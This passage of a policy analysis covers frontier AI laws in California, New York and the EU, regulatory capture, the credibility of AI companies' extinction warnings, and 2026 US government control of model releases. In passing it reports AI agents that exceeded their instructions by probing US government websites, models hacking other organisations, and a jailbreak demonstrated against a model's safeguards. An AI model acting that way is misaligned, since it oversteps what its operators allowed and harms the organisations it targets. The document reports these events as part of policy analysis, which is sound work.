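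New York initially passed a broader law. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it would impose broad obligations without enough detail, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The amendments brought the act into line with California's, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's regulator, however, has more freedom than California's to write further rules for the firms it supervises.

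The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares". If those costs were $5 million a year and ten developers split them equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.0025 percent for one earning $20 billion. Splitting the costs in proportion to revenue would remove the difference.

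The maximum penalties can also be larger relative to revenue for smaller firms. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold and 0.005 percent for one earning $20 billion. In Europe, the maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a firm earning €20 million could be fined three-quarters of its revenue. The European Commission must keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to impose that much for a minor breach, but a small developer may still worry that it could.

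The European rules are more likely to burden a challenger, because they have no revenue exemption and their compute threshold for heavier duties is ten times lower. Since cost is roughly proportional to the number of operations, Sastry and colleagues' estimate implies that a run of 10^25 operations would cost at least $10 million, which many companies can afford. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, adds that European officials can designate smaller models that they think pose a systemic risk. It concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

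CSIS finds that in the United States the most burdensome bills failed, while laws that required what companies already did passed. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law added little to their costs, but a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue may have to write a framework from scratch. This gives the major developers some advantage over new large rivals, though probably not enough to keep those rivals out.

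AI developers' legal duties may grow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier law. The Illinois law requires outside evaluation, which the California and New York laws do not. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) would let the regulator set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks instead of leaving the content to each company.

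Congress could still override much of this. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a draft federal bill from June, the Great American AI Act, that would create a single national framework. The effect of such a law on small firms would depend on whether it kept the state exemptions.

### Evidence from European data protection

The best evidence that a technology law can favour large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent.

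Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The economists measured this with an index that adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares. A market with four equal vendors scores 0.25, and one with three equal vendors scores 0.33. Much of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook. These vendors gained share as the total shrank, although both companies had lobbied to weaken the law.

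Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on smartphone apps. They estimated that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have misused personal data, so losing them may have done some good. The fall in new apps is closer to what critics of AI safety rules fear.

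There are good reasons to doubt that SB 53 would have the same effect. GDPR covers almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, and restricts the data many advertising vendors depended on. SB 53 covers only developers of very large models and lets them keep selling the same product.

GDPR raised market concentration because a website could be in legal trouble if a vendor mishandled its visitors' data, which gave it a reason to choose a vendor it expected to comply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no comparable liability for a business that buys AI from an exempt startup.

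The comparison fits the EU's AI Act better. A company that uses AI for hiring has its own duties under the Act and may need technical information from the underlying model's developer, so it might prefer a supplier with a large compliance department. But the GDPR results cannot predict the size of that effect, because website operators could choose among hundreds of small vendors, while a business looking for a frontier model has only a handful of suppliers.

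### Regulating the firms that use models

Jeremy Howard and other defenders of open models would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. Regulating use could hurt small firms more. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. The developer first makes the system safe to some level, and the specialist then makes it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

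In a simple version with an equal split and round numbers for costs and revenue, their profits are

developer's profit = 2β₁ − β₀²

specialist's profit = 2β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. With no regulation, the developer chooses a level of 1 and the specialist raises it to 2. The table shows what happens if a regulator sets minimum levels.

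| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

If only the specialist has to meet a minimum safety level, the developer can stop working on safety and leave the specialist to reach the required 1.8 alone. The product becomes less safe, the developer's profit rises by a fifth, and the specialist loses almost all of its profit. If both have suitable minimums, the product becomes safer and both earn more, because each can count on the other to do its share of the safety work.

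Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists backfire in a wide range of settings. The example exaggerates the specialist's loss, though, because a real specialist would probably demand a larger share of the revenue. SB 53 requires disclosure, not a minimum level of safety, so the model does not show that the law makes anyone safer. The model still shows that sparing the largest developers from safety rules can hurt the small firms that depend on them.

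### Metcalf's warning about capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are unusually open to capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". The GDPR results alone are not evidence of capture in this sense, because costs that fall harder on small firms count as capture only if a powerful organisation has exploited them.

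Metcalf argues that large firms could capture AI regulation, shutting out smaller developers and leaving customers with fewer choices. He gives three reasons. The technology is so complicated that officials need help from the companies they regulate. The possible harm is so great that people may accept costly rules without asking who gains from them. And a few rich firms dominate the industry, which gives them the means and a strong reason to influence a regulator. He cites surveys in which 62 to 79 percent of people favoured AI regulation, and argues that how the rules are made matters as much as the goals the public supports.

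These conditions make capture easier, but they do not prove that it has happened. The last one also has a benefit. If only a few companies make the most dangerous models, those companies have more influence, but a legislature can also practically write a narrow law that exempts everyone else.

Metcalf also reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them inadequate or underdeveloped. The American laws give some support to his pessimism. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and lets the state fine it for breaking that framework, so a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The framework must also explain how the developer uses "industry-consensus best practices", which the leading firms have the most power to shape. Both features could lead to weak-rule capture, even though the exemption protects small firms from an entry barrier.

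Independent inspection would help, but it has its own weaknesses. A New York State Senate bill would forbid large developers from tying an outside verifier's pay to its findings or hiring one with a financial stake in the company. Until 2029, however, each developer could choose its own verifier. A verifier that wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had with the banks that paid them.

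Dickinson would avoid most of these problems by relying on general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud. General law applies to everyone and leaves companies fewer technical definitions to influence. He also warns that agencies update specialised rules slowly because the procedures for changing them have become burdensome. But lawsuits have fixed costs too. A company earning $20 billion can afford years of litigation that would ruin a startup, so general law does not necessarily favour small firms.

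### What exemptions miss

Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. He suggests judging a law by its practical effect on companies instead of by its text. He gives no figures, but an exempt firm could still bear costs in several ways.

A legislature can later narrow the exemption for smaller firms. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that those companies' models may become dangerous and require new legislation. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It cannot change them itself, which gives small firms some protection from a sudden expansion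 of the law. The European Commission has more freedom because it can adjust the compute threshold without a new act of parliament.

The compute threshold could also become too high as algorithms improve, and the law would then not cover dangerous models from any company, including the richest. A lower threshold would cover those models but also bring in more small developers, and a threshold based on tested capability would require someone to pay for the tests.

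Even if the definitions stay the same, a successful startup will outgrow the revenue exemption. A company with $20 million in revenue that grows tenfold a year reaches $500 million in about 17 months. Its investors will therefore consider the cost of compliance long before the company has to pay it. A $2 million bill that arrives only after revenue reaches $500 million is unlikely to deter them. They would worry much more about a requirement that could stop the company from releasing its main product.

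Buyers might also require exempt suppliers to follow the rules. A bank that already reviews its software vendors could ask every AI company for a safety framework and an outside assessment, because using the same questionnaire for all of them is simpler. A startup that refused might lose the contract. This is the part of the GDPR experience most likely to recur under SB 53, although nobody has measured it there. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the contracts that exempt firms signed before and after the law took effect, and by asking firms which customers they lost.

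Compliance costs that other developers pass on to smaller firms are less of a problem. If a frontier developer with $20 billion in revenue passed on the whole $2 million cost, its customers would pay about 0.01 percent more. A startup that spent $1 million a year on access to the developer's models would pay an extra $100.

A law's wording can matter more than its thresholds to open-weight developers, who cannot monitor or recall a model after release. The final version of SB 1047 applied the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled, which made open release possible. But developers still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause critical harm, including versions that strangers had altered at low cost. A developer could try to make safeguards harder to remove, but could not know in advance whether a court would consider that enough. A company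 that sold access through its own servers could instead respond to misuse by cutting off the customer.

SB 53 is easier for open-weight developers to follow. A large developer has to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law does not require it to keep control of the model after release. The developer can test the model, publish the results and then release the weights. A small business does not become a frontier developer by adapting the model, because the definition covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

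That leniency has a safety drawback. Developers must report incidents that they discover, and an open-weight developer will discover fewer because it cannot see what its users are doing. California could learn less about accidents involving open models than about accidents involving models run on a company's own servers, even if open models caused just as many.

New York's law may be harder for open-weight developers to avoid. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company that sells access can block customers in New York, but one that publishes a model cannot stop people there from downloading and running it.

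The EU exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce that risk regardless of how they release them. Open-weight developers can comply if regulators accept thorough testing and strong safeguards before release. But if regulators insist on continuous monitoring or the power to withdraw a model, only companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply. Small firms that rely on downloaded models would then have to pay those companies for access, even though the law placed no duties on the small firms themselves.

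## Whether a company's interest discredits its warnings

Most people cannot check for themselves whether advanced AI could kill millions, so they rely on experts, many of whom work for companies that sell AI. Critics charge that these companies do not believe their own warnings, that the warnings are false, and that they distract from harm AI is already doing.

Any of these charges could be true without the others. An executive might exaggerate a danger to impress investors and turn out to be right about it, or might be sincere and wrong. A sincere and accurate warning might still take up time that a legislature needed to address biased hiring software. Each charge also needs different evidence. Private messages and choices that go against the company's interests bear on whether the executive is sincere. Technical arguments and experiments bear on whether the warning is true, and the record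 of hearings and bills bears on whether it distracted legislators.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, combines several charges against the extinction thesis, calling it unsupported, an "ideological distraction" and a cause of regulatory capture. Most of the paper's evidence concerns what AI could do. El Louadi wrote that, by November 2025, nobody had observed AI redesigning itself without human direction or showing its own strategic awareness. Such evidence can go out of date, and the attack on Hugging Face came only eight months later. But even in 2025 it could not establish that the thesis was a distraction, because a false alarm may take up very little of anyone's time.

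### The genetic fallacy

Judging a claim true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy. An alarm salesman who says there are burglars in the neighbourhood earns a commission if you buy, but the commission doesn't affect the number of burglars.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) say that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and giving executives a leading role in debates about regulation. Companies would gain these benefits whether or not the danger was real, so the benefits cannot show that it is unreal.

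A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* compared talk of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and said it benefited technology firms. The philosopher Huw Price criticises the editorial. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that people who assess a risk should ignore attacks on the motives of those who raise it, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice.

A company's motives hardly matter when it publishes a test that anyone can repeat. But outsiders can't check much of what AI companies say. When a company describes how an unreleased model behaved in its own laboratory, for example, outsiders have to take its word, and they have good reason to ask what it gains from being believed.

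### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a warning should change someone's mind. Let *p* be the person's belief, before the warning, that the danger is serious. Let *a* be the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were serious, and *b* the probability that the speaker would give it anyway. The belief after the warning should be

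pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the person starts at 10 percent. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Who gives the warning | *a* | *b* | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms that profit from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14 percent |
| Scientists with no stake | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 / 0.15, or 40 percent |
| Firms that would usually hide a real danger | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.03 / 0.57, or about 5 percent |

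The firms in the top row are more likely than the scientists to warn of a real danger, but their warning is weaker evidence because they would probably have given it even if there were no danger. An interest therefore weakens testimony but doesn't make it worthless.

A firm's warning is evidence against a danger only if the firm is less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not. AlgorithmWatch compares the AI industry to cigarette makers, which did hide a real danger. AI companies have resembled them less closely since the summer of 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had hacked other organisations.

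The same discount applies to companies that dismiss the danger. Suppose a firm that sells open-weight models would call the risk negligible with probability 0.9 if it were negligible and 0.6 if it were serious. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that the risk is serious should lower that estimate only to about 7 percent after hearing the firm's reassurance.

Repeated warnings from executives add less evidence than they seem to, because executives who have the same incentives and read the same research are not independent. If five executives each gave the warning in the top row and their statements were independent, belief would rise from 10 to about 46 percent. Without that independence, the fifth warning may add almost nothing to the first.

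Price would say that even a weak warning deserves attention if the possible disaster is large enough. He suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. If a "serious" danger meant only a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, being 14 percent confident that the danger was serious would still imply an extinction risk of about one in 7,000, or about 1,400 times Price's limit.

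A warning that AI might kill millions is a strong reason to investigate, but it does not justify any particular rule, because rules can do great harm too. A company's interest affects its advice about rules more than its warning about the danger. Anthropic could be right about the danger and still recommend the rules that suit it best.

### Warnings that came before the companies

Warnings about losing control of AI predate the companies that now repeat them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a fast machine pursuing the wrong purpose. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would build ever more capable successors. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued at length that AI could cause human extinction in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years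 before Anthropic was.

Some founders of AI companies believed that AI could threaten humanity before they had a laboratory to promote. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is good evidence that he was sincere then, but weaker evidence of what he thinks now, after a decade of running a company that depends on building such machines.

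The age of the idea is little evidence of whether it is true. El Louadi counts sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against Good, but Good's argument was about machines that can outdo human engineers. No such machine existed for most of those sixty years, so the prediction could not be tested during that time.

Scientists who do not work for an AI laboratory have also given the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023, mainly to criticise the company freely, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They also point out that many people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, including academics and politicians, do not share the executives' possible financial motives. Price mentions Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

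These people are closer to the scientists in the table, but they may have other interests. Russell's research centre has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor invested early in Anthropic. A scientist can also gain an audience by predicting disaster. People who sign a statement choose to do so, so anyone applying Bayes' rule should also count the experts who decline to warn. One of them, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, has called the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative.

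Surveys reduce this problem because they also reach researchers who would never sign a public letter. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That estimate is hard to explain as marketing, though it is far from a consensus that disaster is likely.

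Testimony matters less when people can examine the argument itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the claim that capable AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. If the challenge succeeds, it weakens Hinton's warning as much as Altman's, and people can assess it without knowing either man's financial interests.

### What the companies have done

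A general warning costs a company nothing, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than stopping work on a product, which costs money.

OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it was preparing to release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's largest training run was also on hold, and new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covered. OpenAI said it would not pass that cost on to customers.

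The monitoring could add about $1 billion a year in costs if it covered a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026. The procedures are also strict as written. Fortune (2026) reports that staff must pause a training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised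 behaviour.

An insincere company might have done some of this too. The pauses followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or new laws. On 10 August, members of Congress had asked for hearings with the chief executives, citing the hacks (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. Saying that a model may have critical hacking abilities also advertises how capable it is. The second pause lasted only until 1 October, according to OpenAI's later account.

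OpenAI's delayed release is the best evidence of its sincerity, because the company gave up sales over a model's behaviour in testing while its competitors could keep selling theirs. But the delay suggests that OpenAI fears agents that exceed their instructions, which is much narrower than a fear of extinction.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. But according to VandeHei and Allen, by the end of November the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

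The companies keep building what they say could be catastrophic, and this is the obvious evidence that their warnings are insincere. They answer that if they stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. That may be true, but it could excuse almost any pace, so staying in the race is a poor test of what they believe. A better test is how they treat safety when doing the right thing would not put them far behind, such as when employees want to talk to outsiders about risks.

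OpenAI does worse on that test. Swoboda and colleagues cite a July 2024 *Washington Post* report that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks in its technology.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had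 nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers' account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. If it is right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outside evaluator, which would seriously undermine its promises of openness. It would be weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders believe in the danger, since a company can fear its own technology and still want to control what others learn about it.

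The three researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety. If employees who disagree keep quiet, outsiders hear only the version management approves, which affects how much weight to give OpenAI's statements.

Employees' warnings may be more informative than their employers'. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Many AI company employees own shares, so they would lose money if their employers took that advice. American courts admit some second-hand statements for a similar reason, because the speaker had a lot to lose by making them. Still, the employees are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of their colleagues disagree.

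### Whether the warnings distract

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
- companies steer public debate towards future risks;
- politicians concentrate on laws for future AI.

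According to the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harm.

One paper finds little support for the argument that AI companies warn of catastrophe to serve their own interests. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear of AI and the growth of investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing risks down, so companies don't need to raise alarm to gain influence. Nor did warnings of catastrophe stop Governor Newsom from acting on present problems, since he signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, which was aimed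 at catastrophic risk.

They accept that there could be trade-offs. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might think this ineffective.

The reply about investment is persuasive. The reply about politicians is weaker, because Newsom's deepfake bills show that present harms got some attention, but not how much they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium on training. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument, which readers can do because the paper states every premise.

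Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants recruited online: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

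Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated the likelihood and impact of those outcomes.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, existential headlines did lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. But this effect narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

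This is good evidence against a strong, immediate effect on the public. But reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage, and a participant can give every risk a high score. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on them have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction are unlikely to distract the public much or to create much public demand for the costly rules that free-market critics expect.

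### What lawmakers pay attention to

Unlike survey respondents, lawmakers have limited time to divide among risks, so the distraction charge depends mostly on what they do.

Two studies counted which risks American officials mention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model's classification of 684 proposed and enacted federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI, most published between 2023 and 2025.

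| Risk | Share of federal documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 27 percent | 44 percent |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16 percent | 16 percent |
| Unfair discrimination | 13 percent | 61 percent |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 6 percent | 0 percent |
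| Inequality and worse jobs | 5 percent | 44 percent |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 3 percent | 16 percent |

Only 38 federal documents mention rogue AI, the usual subject of extinction warnings, and only 10 of those describe measures against it in detail. No state report mentions it, so at the state level, at least, there was little talk of extinction that could have drawn attention away from present harms.

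The federal figures are less clear. More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, and people who warn of catastrophe also worry about such capabilities. Concentrated power appears in the fewest documents, which fits the critics' complaint that officials neglect it. But military and intelligence concerns could explain the interest in dangerous capabilities without any influence from AI executives. The counts also cannot show whether one subject displaced another.

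Changes over time would be better evidence. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 congressional hearings held in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. It found that Congress began the year discussing a new federal agency for AI and ended it examining specific harms and their remedies. The distraction charge predicts the opposite, but the industry would have liked this result.

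Lawmakers continued to discuss present harms afterwards. In February 2026 a House committee debated whether bias in AI hiring tools required new rules or companies could police themselves under existing law (Bloomberg Law, *Lawmakers Weigh Government's Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers*, 2026). At a congressional roundtable that April, members raised government data in chatbots, fake pornographic images and the destruction of humanity in a single session (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

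Both counts predate the hacks of summer 2026. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes growing concern in both parties that developers could lose control of frontier models. The timing suggests that incidents moved Congress more than three years of warnings had. Researchers could now test the distraction charge properly by counting hearings and bills on hiring software, deepfakes and surveillance before and after July 2026, and checking whether they fell most in the committees that took up frontier AI.

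## What governments have done with their power over AI

Between June and August 2026, while Congress debated frontier AI, the Trump administration gained a large say over which models American companies could release, without any new law. Officials cited hacking and national security.

### How Washington came to control model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with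 other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The order makes all this voluntary and says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court.

The test measures only hacking, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from President Biden's concern with AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The White House denied overseeing models at all. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

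On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, a letter from the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

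The government and Anthropic disagree about why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known and that, it said, other public models could also find.

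Both accounts come from interested parties. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had little reason to invent a problem. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the only reason. Tech Policy Press mentions another explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

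On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear what had changed officials' minds.

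Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was limiting the release at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Officials finished the framework for early access in August and told companies they would not publish it. AI Now Institute reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would know the details. Some details have leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes limits on which employees can use a model during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who uses it. Companies submit closed models, and nothing in the framework restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework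 means for China* (2026).

### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models the system covered, who had seen the rules, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. Adam Conner, who works for a liberal think tank, had already argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single measure amounts to a licence, but that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat a government request as an order.

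At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

Critics on the right agree with Conner. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had created the "de facto involuntary licensing" he had predicted. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the secret system looked "more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden.

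Companies that need an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Under this system, most companies cannot read the criteria, while the largest firms know what the government will ask of them. This puts new rivals at a disadvantage, but it is not yet evidence of entry-barrier capture, because nobody has shown that the large firms asked for secrecy, and one of them was also the first to have its models withdrawn.

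Sacks defended the June action as a last resort, yet in August he attacked Amodei's proposed regulator as a "DMV for AI". A company can prepare for a regular examination, and officials would find it harder to use one against a firm they dislike, though Sacks could argue that an emergency power used once does less harm than an agency that examines every model. Conner points out that an administration with secret rules could give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, but he offers no evidence that this has happened.

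### What a company could do about it

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power it used. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable is different because the user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that a rival could copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay responds that the rule about foreigners inside the United States already exempts finished programs, even though an expert can painstakingly reconstruct the original code from them.

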